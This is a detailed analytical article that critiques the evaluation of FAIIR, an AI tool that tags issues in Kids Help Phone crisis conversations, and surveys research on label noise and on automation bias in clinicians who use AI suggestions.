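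FAIIR combines three copies of Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, each trained slightly differently. The team first hid 15% of the words or word fragments in each conversation and trained the models to guess them from the surrounding text. This training is *self-supervised*, meaning that the text supplies the answers and nobody has to label it. The team then trained the models on 422,385 conversations to predict the responders' tags, used another 140,795 for tuning, and kept the remaining 140,795 as a retrospective test set.

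The tool reads up to 2,000 word fragments, enough for about 95% of conversations. The team added a sentence to the top of each transcript stating the conversation's priority. A triage algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line sets this priority from the texter's first message. FAIIR scores each of the 19 tags and assigns every tag that scores at least 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 would have produced fewer wrong tags, but Obadinma and colleagues preferred to include some irrelevant tags rather than miss important ones.

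### Scores against the responders' tags

On the retrospective test set, FAIIR had a recall of 0.81, a precision of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.64. These are averages over conversations, so a conversation with one tag counts as much as one with six. The team also reports an accuracy of 94%, but a tool that never assigned a tag would reach about 91% if responders used about 1.7 tags per conversation, as they did in a later batch.

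Results varied widely between tags:

| Tag | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party (texter is worried about someone else) | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Suicide | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Did not engage | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Physical abuse | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Other | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Only half of the conversations that FAIIR tagged "Did not engage" had that tag from the responder. This should be one of the easiest tags to apply, because the transcript shows whether the texter replied. FAIIR can recognise a texter asking for help on a friend's behalf, so it can presumably tell when a texter doesn't reply. It is more likely that responders apply the tag inconsistently, for example to some but not all texters who reply once and then stop. If so, this problem with the original labels can be seen without expert review.

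As in the Lebanese helpline study, the split was random and repeat texters could appear in both the training and test sets. Texters averaged about two conversations each, so many probably did appear in both, which may have made the test slightly too easy.

The team then scored FAIIR on 84,832 conversations from February to September 2023. Recall was 0.79 and F1 was 0.62, each two points lower than before. (The preprint's discussion section gives drops of 6 to 8%, which don't match its other figures.) Drops of two points are a good sign that the tool can cope with new texters and new topics, such as that year's natural disasters. But the team scored it against the same kind of unreviewed tags it had learned from. If responders tend to overlook emotional abuse, a tool that has learned to do the same will score well in both periods. The later test shows that FAIIR imitates responders' tagging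 about as well on new conversations as on old ones, but it can't show whether the tagging is right.

The imitation isn't exact, because the low cut-off makes FAIIR more generous than the people it learned from. By a rough calculation from the figures for each tag, it assigned about 2.6 tags per conversation in the later batch, compared with the responders' 1.7. (This assumes that the preprint's table for that batch has its two cut-offs swapped, since it shows higher recall at the stricter one, which is impossible.)

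Obadinma and colleagues also compared F1 across demographic groups, using conversations whose texters had filled in an optional survey. F1 ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, and they concluded that FAIIR performs equitably. Some groups were tiny, with as few as ten conversations. The analysis also treated the responders' tags as correct, so if responders misread one group's conversations more often, a tool that copied their mistakes would still look fair.

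### Whether the tool ran live

The team calls the later test "silent testing", but it appears to have involved only scoring a batch of stored records. Their methods description doesn't mention a live data feed, a trigger for each prediction or a log of failures. They describe real-time tagging as their immediate next step, which implies that FAIIR hadn't done it yet. Vector Institute's *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (May 2025) still listed use in frontline work as a future direction.

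Kids Help Phone uses a different AI tool from FAIIR live. The organization says it introduced automatic triage of texts in 2018 so that high-risk texters reach a responder within seconds. FAIIR's suggestions would come after the conversation ends, when responders choose tags.

Some descriptions of the project blur this difference. In CTV News' *Kids Help Phone seeking help from AI tech to meet demand*, Roxana Sultan, Vector's chief data officer and one of the study's authors, describes a model that finds trigger words in what a young person writes and flags the related issue. The preprint's abstract connects identifying issues with emergency rescues and mandatory reporting of abuse. A tool could help with these if it worked during the conversation, but the team tested FAIIR on finished transcripts and didn't measure whether it saves responders time.

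### Two reviews of the same 40 conversations

Twelve trained responders took part in the expert review. Six of them read each conversation independently, three in an open review and three in a blind review, which gave 240 reviews.

In the open review, responders marked whether they agreed with each of FAIIR's tags and added any that were missing. FAIIR had assigned 165 tags, or about four per conversation. Agreement averaged 90.9% and ranged from 33% to 100%, and a majority of responders thought that FAIIR had missed 13 tags. Responders disagreed with it more often about grief, self-harm, physical abuse, and eating or body image. The high average obscures this weaker agreement, which matters most for the two of these issues that can involve immediate danger.

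In the blind review, responders chose primary tags for the most pressing issues and secondary tags for minor ones. The team then used five different rules to decide which tags were correct:

- all three reviewers chose the tag as primary
- at least two chose it as primary
- at least two chose it as primary or secondary
- at least one chose it as primary
- at least one chose it as primary or secondary

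They scored FAIIR's tags and the original tags under each rule and averaged the results.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIIR | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Original tags | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

FAIIR was ahead under all five rules, which matters because the lenient rules favor a tagger that assigns many tags, as FAIIR does. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of tags assigned for each correct tag available, which is about 1.3 for FAIIR and 1.1 for the original tags. FAIIR therefore assigned roughly 20% more tags than the responders had. The extra tags help explain its higher recall, but they would normally lower precision, and FAIIR's precision was also higher.

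The preprint is inconsistent about which review produced which figures. One passage describes the blind reviewers as commenting on FAIIR's tags, and the caption of the chart comparing FAIIR with the original tags refers to open review. The study design resolves most of this. The 90.9% figure must come from the open reviewers, because only they were shown tags to agree or disagree with. The F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.47 almost certainly come from the blind review, as the main text states, since only the blind reviewers sorted tags into primary and secondary.

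### How 90.9% agreement fits with a precision of 0.62

Both figures measure how often reviewers supported FAIIR's tags on the same 40 conversations. Agreement of 90.9% would mean that reviewers accepted about 150 of the 165 tags, but a precision of 0.62 would mean that they chose only about 100 of them unprompted.

The two groups were doing different tasks. Open reviewers decided whether a suggested tag was acceptable. Blind reviewers had to think of the tag themselves and consider it worth recording, and under the stricter rules it counted only if colleagues chose it too. Suppose a texter has had a fight with their parents, and FAIIR assigns "relationship", "anxiety/stress", "depressed" and "isolated". Open reviewers might reasonably accept all four, which would give 100% agreement. Now suppose all three blind reviewers choose "relationship", two add "anxiety/stress", one adds "depressed"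 and nobody thinks of "isolated". FAIIR's precision is 25% if all three must choose a tag, 50% if two must, and 75% if one is enough.

Automation bias may also have raised the 90.9%, since seeing a tag on the screen can make it seem more apt. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of the easier task, because the open and blind reviewers saw different information and did different tasks.

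The team also did not run an open review of the responders' original tags, so only the blind review compares them with FAIIR's. In an open review, reviewers might have accepted 90% of the original tags as well, because most were probably defensible. The 90.9% is therefore no evidence that FAIIR's tags are better than the responders'.

Vector Institute's summary makes the figure sound even stronger by describing it as agreement with responders "within the prospective silent testing phase". This suggests that FAIIR matched 91% of responders' tags on new conversations, but the figure comes from reviewers who saw FAIIR's answers on 40 hand-picked conversations. AI wrote the first draft of the summary and people edited it, so either could have introduced the mistake.

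### How much the choice of conversations matters

The team deliberately chose difficult conversations to see whether FAIIR could handle nuance and to get better labels for refining it. Both aims are sensible, but this selection makes the 40 conversations a poor basis for comparing FAIIR with responders in general.

Obadinma and colleagues drew 20 of the conversations at random from those in the test set with four or more original tags. They call this group representative, yet the average conversation in the later batch had 1.7 tags. They chose some of the other 20 to cover all 19 tags, some because they were long but had only one or two tags, and "the last few" because the original tags looked wrong or incomplete. In the methods section, they also mention cases where FAIIR was confident but disagreed with the original tags.

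If researchers pick conversations because the labels look wrong, the labels will score badly on them. The preprint doesn't give the number of conversations picked this way. As a rough illustration, suppose it was eight of the 40, and that on those eight the original tags had an F1 of 0.2 and FAIIR had 0.7. On the other 32, the original tags would then have an F1 of about 0.54 and FAIIR about 0.63, so the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.09. Eliminating the gap would take about 14 such conversations, which is more than "a few". Hand-picked labelling errors therefore probably exaggerate FAIIR's advantage but don't explain all of it.

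The 20 conversations with many tags may also have put the original labels at a disadvantage. A conversation can have four tags because the texter had four problems or because the responder tags liberally. If the responder tags liberally, blind reviewers will reject some of the tags, which lowers the precision of the original labels. FAIIR had no equivalent disadvantage on these 20, because the team didn't select them for having unusually many FAIIR tags.

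Results on ordinary conversations could differ a lot. Suppose a texter is upset about an exam, the responder tags "anxiety/stress", and blind reviewers would choose only that tag. The original label then has an F1 of 1, while FAIIR's F1 is 0.5 if it assigns the same tag and two more. Single-issue conversations are probably common, given the average of 1.7 tags, but the review included few of them.

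The team reports that FAIIR's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they used an unpaired t-test, which doesn't account for both sets of tags coming from the same conversations. No test can correct for how the 40 conversations were selected, so although the p-value can help rule out chance as an explanation for the gap on those 40, it can't support a claim about the other 700,000.

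A better comparison would use a few hundred randomly chosen conversations and only blind reviewers. It should also score each reviewer against the others, which the preprint doesn't do. If a typical expert has an F1 of 0.5 against the others, the original tags, at 0.47, are about as good as an expert's, and their low score mostly reflects how subjective tagging is. If a typical expert scores 0.8, the original tags are poor, and FAIIR's are too, though less so.

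### Cut-offs adjusted on the same reviews

After the blind review, the team changed FAIIR's cut-offs so it would assign common tags less often and rare tags more often. They raised the cut-off to 0.4 for anxiety/stress, depressed and relationship, and to 0.3 for suicide and isolated. They lowered it to 0.2 for the other 14 tags. When they scored the adjusted tool against the same blind reviews, precision rose from 0.62 to 0.66 and recall fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

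The team used the same reviews to choose the cut-offs and to test them, so the gain in precision is likely to be smaller on new conversations. This doesn't affect the main comparison, 0.64 against 0.47, which uses the original cut-off of 0.25.

The team also ran the adjusted tool on the later batch. It applied the anxiety/stress tag much more selectively, with precision rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and recall falling from 0.79 to 0.63. That may well suit responders who find the tag overused. But the team again scored the tool against the responders' own tags, so this run can't confirm that the new cut-offs bring FAIIR closer to expert opinion.

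Raising the cut-off for suicide is harder to justify. Recall for that tag fell from 0.87 to 0.85 in the later batch, so FAIIR missed roughly 300 more of the approximately 14,800 conversations that responders had tagged as suicide. Obadinma and colleagues first chose a low cut-off to avoid missing crucial tags, and suicide is the clearest example. They raised it because the tag is common, but a tag can be common without being overused. The extra misses matter little if FAIIR only helps with paperwork, because the responder has already read the conversation. They would matter much more if Kids Help Phone used the tags to decide which conversations a supervisor should check.

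### The team's explanation and how to test it

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the reviewers' preference for FAIIR to its self-supervised training, which they think gave it a strong grasp of context. This is plausible, because a model trained to guess hidden words in hundreds of thousands of conversations should learn how young people write about their problems without learning any responder's mistakes.

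Their own comparison of models gives the idea only mixed support. Before building FAIIR, they trained four models on a sample of 50,000 conversations. Longformer and a version of BERT, an older language model, each reached an F1 of 0.56 against the original tags. BERT can read only 512 word fragments at a time, fewer than a typical conversation contains, so reading more of the conversation gave Longformer no clear advantage. But this version of BERT had already had self-supervised training on conversations, which may have made up for its shorter input limit.

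FAIIR's final F1 of 0.64 is higher, but the team had added self-supervised training on Kids Help Phone's conversations, used about 14 times as much tagged data and combined three models. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

A direct test would train two versions of FAIIR that differ only in the self-supervised step and score both against blind reviewers on new conversations. Longformer had already been trained on general text in a similar way, so this would isolate the effect of the extra training on crisis conversations. An easier test would train a simple word-frequency model, like the one SafeUT's researchers used for comparison, on the same tags. Such a model uses almost no context. If reviewers also agreed with it more than with the original tags, something other than context would have to explain the result. For example, a model trained on tags from thousands of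 responders may average out their individual mistakes.

### The 2026 study of 39 labels and generated keyphrases

Obadinma and colleagues consider the fixed list of 19 tags FAIIR's main limitation, because the tool can't tag a problem that isn't on the list. Badawi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FAIIR, tried two remedies. One was the longer list of 39 labels, and the other was to have a language model write up to five short phrases about each conversation, such as "caregiver burden" or "forced marriage". For both they used Llama 3, a general-purpose model that Kids Help Phone can run on its own computers. Unlike FAIIR, it wasn't trained on responders' tags, so it couldn't have learned their tagging habits.

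Three responders reviewed each of 129 conversations, and the sample was again weighted towards difficult ones. Each responder chose and ranked up to five of the 39 labels per conversation. When only labels that all three responders had ranked in their top two were counted, Llama 3's accuracy was 96%, which the abstract presents as expert-level reliability. But at most two labels per conversation can meet that condition, so a model that assigned no labels would score at least 95%, and 97% if the average conversation had one such label. Recall is more informative, and Llama 3 found 67% of the labels that met the strict condition but only 40% of those that any responder had chosen.

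In an open review of the keyphrases, responders judged whether each phrase applied to the conversation, and they accepted 81%. Acceptance was highest in conversations about racism (100%), ableism (96%) and suicide (94%), and lowest for sexism and pranks (53% each). In about three-quarters of the responses, reviewers rated the phrases as more effective than FAIIR's tags. The survey statements refer to "the new key phrases", so the reviewers knew which system was new, and some may have rated it more generously for that reason.

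The researchers also converted the phrases back into the original 19 tags. The best conversion method had an F1 of 0.49, against 0.71 for FAIIR. They took the 0.71 from the journal article. It is higher than the preprint's two averages, both 0.64, so it may come from a particular consensus rule or a revised analysis. Either way, the keyphrases are a poor replacement for the tags for counting the same issues from year to year.

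The phrases are useful for finding issues that the list of labels leaves out. They picked up residential school survivors, immigration problems and microaggressions, none of which had a label even among the 39. Badawi and colleagues argue that a model can be very accurate within a set of labels even when the labels are inadequate. This is a fair criticism of every score in the FAIIR study, including the agreement with blind reviewers, because those reviewers had to choose from the same 19 tags.

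An analyst at Kids Help Phone normally uses keyword searches to find conversations on particular topics for reports and funding applications. For bullying, 14 of 20 conversations found through keyphrases were relevant, compared with 5 of 20 found by the analyst. For body image, 11 of 15 found through keyphrases were relevant, compared with 8 of 15 found by the analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

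Both methods are listed with a recall of 100%, and in every case accuracy equals precision. That can happen only if the researchers scored just the conversations that each search returned, so a relevant conversation that a search missed could not count against it. This is the same partial verification problem as with Cerebral's unflagged messages, and reviewing a random sample of the conversations that neither search returned would remedy it here too.

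## Why reviewers can agree more with a tool than with the original labels

FAIIR learned to tag conversations from Kids Help Phone's responders, yet blind reviewers agreed with it more than with the responders. When this happens, the tool is sometimes more accurate than the labels it learned from and sometimes only appears to be, and several causes may contribute in the same study. Different causes would lead to different results in further tests, so researchers can usually tell them apart with a few extra reviews or a change to the scoring.

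### Training can average out individual mistakes

Suppose responders decide whether each conversation involves bullying, and each decision has a 20% chance of being wrong. They will tag about 80% of the conversations that involve bullying and about 20% of the others. A tool trained on many such conversations learns these rates. If it assigns the tag whenever it estimates that responders would tag more than half of similar conversations, it will be right about both groups, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

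More generally, take a group of conversations that look alike to the tool. Let q be the share that truly involve bullying and e the chance that a label is wrong:

share tagged as bullying = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × q

As long as e is below 50% and is the same for every conversation, this share is above one half exactly when q is above one half. With enough labels, the tool therefore makes the same decisions as if every label had been correct. With only a few similar conversations, chance errors in the labels are more likely to change the tool's decision. If each label is 80% accurate, the majority of three labels is right 90% of the time, the majority of five 94%, and the majority of eleven 99%.

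Now suppose the labels are 80% accurate, the tool is 90% accurate, and three reviewers, each 85% accurate, decide by majority. This panel is right 94% of the time. If all the mistakes are independent, the panel agrees with the tool (or the labels) when both are right or both are wrong:

- Panel and tool: 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 85%
- Panel and labels: 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 76%

Here the panel agrees more with the tool because the tool is better.

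Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this kind of averaging in chess. They trained models to predict the next move in online games between players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The models surpassed the players only when they nearly always made the move they predicted as most likely, which works like a majority vote. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because those players' moves varied less.

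In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts in a fictional world. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, which left the right answer the most common. A yes-or-no tag has only one wrong answer, so averaging fails once more than half of the labels are wrong.

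Khan and Misri (2026) ran an experiment closer to issue tagging, reported in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a language model to sort short messages, for example by topic or urgency, and deliberately made some of its 2,818 training labels wrong. They did the same with a simple model based on word frequencies. "Confusable" errors replace the right label with the wrong one that models most often mistake it for.

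| Errors added to the training labels | Labels still correct | Language model's accuracy | Word-frequency model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 20%, random | 81% | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 61% | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 81% | 79.4% | 75.8% |

With 40% random errors, the language model scored 17 points higher than its labels, but it had already outscored them, at 69.4%, before it saw any of them. The word-frequency model, which started without this advantage, scored only about five points higher than its labels when 40% were wrong, and slightly lower than its labels when 20% were wrong. This partly supports the view of Obadinma and colleagues that earlier training on unlabelled text helped FAIIR overcome poor tags. However, the messages were artificial, and each language-model result with added label errors comes from a single training run.

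To check whether training averages out random mistakes in the tags, developers could change a further 10% of the training tags at random and retrain the tool. If it does, the tool's agreement with blind reviewers should hardly fall. In Khan and Misri's experiment, random errors in a tenth of the labels made no detectable difference. Developers could also compare a tool trained on conversations tagged by a few hundred responders with one trained on the same number of conversations tagged by thousands. If training averages out responders' personal habits, the second tool should agree better with the reviewers.

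Developers can also use the identity of each labeller. Kids Help Phone has only one set of tags per conversation, so nobody can take a majority vote before training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating each labeller's reliability during training. Their method treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

chance of a label = β × (model's probability for it) + (1 − β) / (number of categories)

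Here β is the labeller's estimated reliability, so the model learns little from someone with a low β. On three datasets whose labellers varied in quality, the method came first in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers built these datasets from the best and worst labellers, which probably exaggerates the gain. But if the same method made a helpline's tool agree more with blind reviewers, that would be good evidence that individual responders' mistakes had been reducing the agreement.

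### Systematic mistakes survive training

In the last row of the table above, the language model was 79.4% accurate, about the same as its labels. A 20% rate of confusable errors lowered accuracy almost as much as a 40% rate of random ones. The averaging formula explains why. If responders usually tag emotional abuse by a parent as a relationship problem, e is above 50% for those conversations, so the more labels the tool is trained on, the more reliably it repeats the mistake.

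Khan and Misri's confusable errors were plausible and all pointed to the same wrong answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) suggests that both matter. It tested models that see labelled examples in their instructions. When 30% of the examples had wrong labels, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the errors were random and by 7.0 if each wrong label was one of the three categories most similar to the right one. In a separate test, accuracy fell by 13.2 points more when every wrong label named the same rival category than when the wrong labels were spread out. A wrong label removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for another, which does more damage when the errors all favour the same answer.

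Labeling mistakes are rarely random. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives the example of coders who call a speech pro-immigration only if the speaker values immigrants and also wants looser rules. These coders would all mislabel the same speeches. Similarly, crisis responders who tag "suicide" only when a texter mentions a plan would all miss conversations in which a suicidal texter mentions no plan, and a tool trained on their tags would learn to miss them too.

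Experiments in other fields also found systematic errors more harmful than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that a model learning addition tolerated random errors in up to 80% of its training data, but did worse when it learned from its own biased answers than from randomly corrupted ones of similar accuracy. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), researchers added mistakes to the outlines of hearts in ultrasound images. Systematic mistakes harmed the model more than random ones, which did surprisingly little damage.

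No single label error rate is safe in every case. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels*, a study of 10,604 pathology slides, found that performance dropped once more than about 10% of the labels were wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically why label accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a model will perform. A model inherits the label errors that fit patterns it can learn and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of labels have the same average squared error of 5, but the models trained on them have errors of 3 and 6. The proof covers only simple linear models, but the idea probably applies more widely.

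A model can learn even random labelling mistakes if it trains for too long. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on data with known labelling errors. The models had learned few of the wrong labels after two passes through the data, but reproduced 99 to 100% of them after 40. Removing the examples that the team's method flagged as mislabelled and retraining the models raised accuracy on new images by an average of 11.5 points, while removing the same number of examples at random made little difference. The method was worst at finding errors between similar categories, so cleaning data this way will tend to leave systematic mistakes in place. The FAIIR team trained on the responders' tags for at most three passes, so memorisation was probably a smaller problem there.

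Breaking the results down by tag can show whether the tool averaged out responders' errors or copied them. If training averaged out random slips, reviewers should agree with the tool more often than with the original labels on most tags. If responders share a misconception about one tag and the reviewers don't, the tool should have little or no advantage on that tag.

### Reviewers may have more time or a different question

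Reviewers may also prefer the tool's answers because the original workers had to label in a hurry. A responder tags a tiring conversation just after it ends, perhaps with another texter waiting, while a reviewer can reread the transcript. In that case the labels are worse than they could be, but this doesn't show that the tool is better than an unhurried responder.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) shows how a second look can change people's answers. Two experts labelled texts without seeing the original label or a model's prediction, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. For 69% of the labels they changed, one expert had missed a contradiction that the other had found. Haste could cause the same kind of mistake at a helpline, where it's easier to overlook a sign of abuse than to imagine one. But the experts also heard each other's arguments, so extra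 time wasn't the only reason they changed their minds.

Reviewers may also be answering a different question from the one the original labelers answered. Kids Help Phone's responders must record at least one tag and otherwise use their own discretion. The blind reviewers had to sort tags into pressing and minor ones, which encourages a more thorough search. A responder who recorded only the main problem may have followed the usual practice and still scored badly.

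The reviewers and the responders may not have seen the same text. Before the team trained FAIIR, software removed names and places from the transcripts, and it sometimes also deleted whole sentences or harmless words such as "turkey". The reviewers probably worked from the same edited transcripts as the tool, while the responders had seen the original messages. A responder's correct tag could then look wrong to a reviewer because the sentence that justified it was missing.

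A simple experiment could separate these effects. Responders who hadn't handled the conversations would tag a random sample of finished transcripts. One group would use the ordinary form and time limit, a second would use the same form without a time limit, and a third would have no time limit and also get the reviewers' instructions. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of time, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the instructions. If responders without a time limit agreed with the panel as well as the tool did, giving staff a few more minutes might work as well as giving them the tool.

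### Labels leave out secondary issues

If a responder records only a texter's main problem, the label will have low recall whenever secondary issues also count. A tool that assigns many tags then has an advantage, because extra tags raise recall even if they are assigned carelessly. When Badawi and colleagues assigned each of the 19 Kids Help Phone tags at random with a 50% chance, they found 55% of the correct tags, but only 16% of the tags they assigned were right. When they instead searched their AI-written keyphrases for the tag names, they found only 24% of the correct tags, but 45% of the tags they assigned were right.

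But extra tags may also be correct. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared passages that people and language models had marked in texts, for example as propaganda. Researchers who didn't know whether a person or a model had marked each passage judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations and 45.3% of 108 human ones to be fully correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the correct model annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24% on a strict measure, so a comparison with the human annotations alone would have counted many correct model annotations as mistakes.

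A low cut-off can also recover issues that most responders leave out. Obadinma and colleagues point out that "isolated" could apply to many conversations but that responders may use it selectively. Suppose responders record it in only 30% of the conversations where it applies, and never elsewhere. The tool will then learn a probability of 0.30 for those conversations. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would never assign the tag, but with FAIIR's cut-off of 0.25, it always would. The tool would then disagree with most of the original labels for these conversations, which is an improvement if the helpline wants a full list of issues but not if it wants just the main ones.

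Minor issues that responders left untagged probably don't explain all of FAIIR's advantage, because the tool was also ahead under the three scoring rules that counted only primary tags. To check whether the lead came from assigning more tags, the team could keep only as many of the tool's tags as the responder assigned, choosing those with the highest scores, and see whether the lead disappears. This wouldn't require any new reviews.

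### Researchers may pick cases with bad labels

The choice of cases can reverse a comparison even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose researchers take 20 random cases, then add 10 that they picked because the original labels were wrong:

| | Cases | Labels right | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Picked as mislabelled | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 24 |

The tool is right in 80% of the cases in both groups, so the selection doesn't inflate its accuracy. But the selection lowers the labels' accuracy from 90% to 60%, because it raises the share of mislabelled cases from 10% to 40%. As a result, the tool is right in 24 cases and the labels in 18, although the tool is less accurate than the labels on ordinary cases.

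This is a risk for any study that includes cases because they look mislabelled, as Kids Help Phone's did. A study can check for this by recording why each case was included and reporting the results for each group separately. Only the random cases can support a claim about the service as a whole. If reviewers also agree more with the tool than with the original labels on those cases, selection doesn't explain the result. The hand-picked cases can still show whether the tool catches known mistakes, and the table suggests that it could do this well even if it's worse than staff overall.

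### The tool and the reviewers may share the same errors

Suppose the panel is again right 94% of the time, and the tool is only 80% accurate, the same as the labels. If the tool repeats every one of the panel's mistakes, the two agree on those 6% of cases and on the 80% where the tool is right, or 86% in total. A tool that is 90% accurate but makes its mistakes independently would agree with the panel slightly less often, 85% of the time. Even a tool that was right only 71% of the time would agree with the panel in 77% of cases if it repeated all the panel's mistakes, compared with 76% for the labels.

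The reviewers at Kids Help Phone were themselves responders, so shared errors should raise their agreement with the original labels too. Shared errors can explain why reviewers agree more with the tool only if the tool shares more of the reviewers' errors than the labels do. This is quite likely because training averages over many responders, which removes individual slips but keeps the misconceptions that most of them hold. A majority vote among reviewers does the same. The tool and the panel can therefore have similar misconceptions, while the original labels contain those misconceptions plus many random slips. The tool's higher agreement would then reflect a real reduction in slips, but the shared misconceptions would make both the tool and the panel look more accurate than they are.

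Two experiments show that models can appear more accurate than they are when the labels used to check them share errors with their training labels. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put the same mistakes into both sets of labels, and the models appeared to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) describes small models that learn where people are looking, some from human annotations and others from labels generated by larger models. Two models trained on generated labels had average errors of about 0.17 when the researchers scored them on labels from the same source. They appeared better than the model trained on human annotations, which had an error of 0.21, but mainly because they had learned to imitate their source. Reviewers who judge cases afresh provide a much better check, but the advantage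 is smaller if they all had the same training as the people who supplied the labels.

A panel can't detect its own blind spots, so this check needs outsiders. Clinicians from another organisation could review a random sample. If the tool's lead over the original labels shrank, shared conventions would be a likely reason. Kids Help Phone could also ask texters what they wanted help with, in the optional survey it already sends after each conversation. Only about 17% of texters fill in the survey, and they may not be typical, but their answers wouldn't depend on how the service trains its responders.

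## Experiments on how seeing the tool's output changes a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers may also agree with a tool because they saw its answer before forming their own. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong is called *automation bias*. Neither the open review at Kids Help Phone nor Cerebral's live test could measure it, because the researchers didn't plant any suggestions they knew to be wrong.

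Other researchers have tested how seeing a tool's output changes a reviewer's judgement. In the basic experiment, reviewers judge similar cases with no suggestion, a correct one or a deliberately wrong one, in random order. Ideally, each case appears in all three versions, with each version shown to different reviewers, so that the hard cases don't all end up in one condition.

One main measure is the *switch rate*, which is how often reviewers adopt a suggestion that differs from their own answer. The other is reviewers' accuracy when the suggestion is wrong, which researchers should compare with accuracy on the same cases without a suggestion. If reviewers get 70% of these cases right alone and 50% right with the wrong suggestions, the suggestions lower their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

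### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
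|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are very large, but they compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine the benefit of the first with the harm of the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to a real product.

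A newer study used a commercial tool and its real mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then again with the tool six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Practice from the first reading may explain some of the rise in specificity, but it can hardly explain why the readers missed more cancers.

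Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less thoroughly at the cancers the tool had missed. Cerebral's staff may likewise have read unflagged messages less carefully once they had a detector.

### Clinicians using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

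That average includes the three cases without errors. If scores on those were unaffected, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

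| First answers | Decisions | Physician changed to the tool's answer or gave up a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong | 48 | 17 (35%) |

The choice of denominator can make the second problem look small. Those 17 mistakes are 35% of the decisions in which the tool could have misled someone who was right, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports a rate over all assessments, for experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. After seeing the AI's estimate, the experts gave up a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a wrong one in 29. The advice therefore did more harm than good on this measure, even though the overall rate was low.

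Chanda and colleagues count 23 correct answers that became wrong, six more than appear in the table. In those six, the tool must have agreed with the physician's correct first answer, so deference to a wrong suggestion can't explain the change. People sometimes change their minds simply because they look at a case again, so a careful experiment would include a group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any suggestion.

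Evidence from clinics is less alarming. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. Doctors are therefore unlikely to have copied the report wholesale, though a doctor can follow a wrong suggestion without copying its wording.

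### Annotators shown suggested labels

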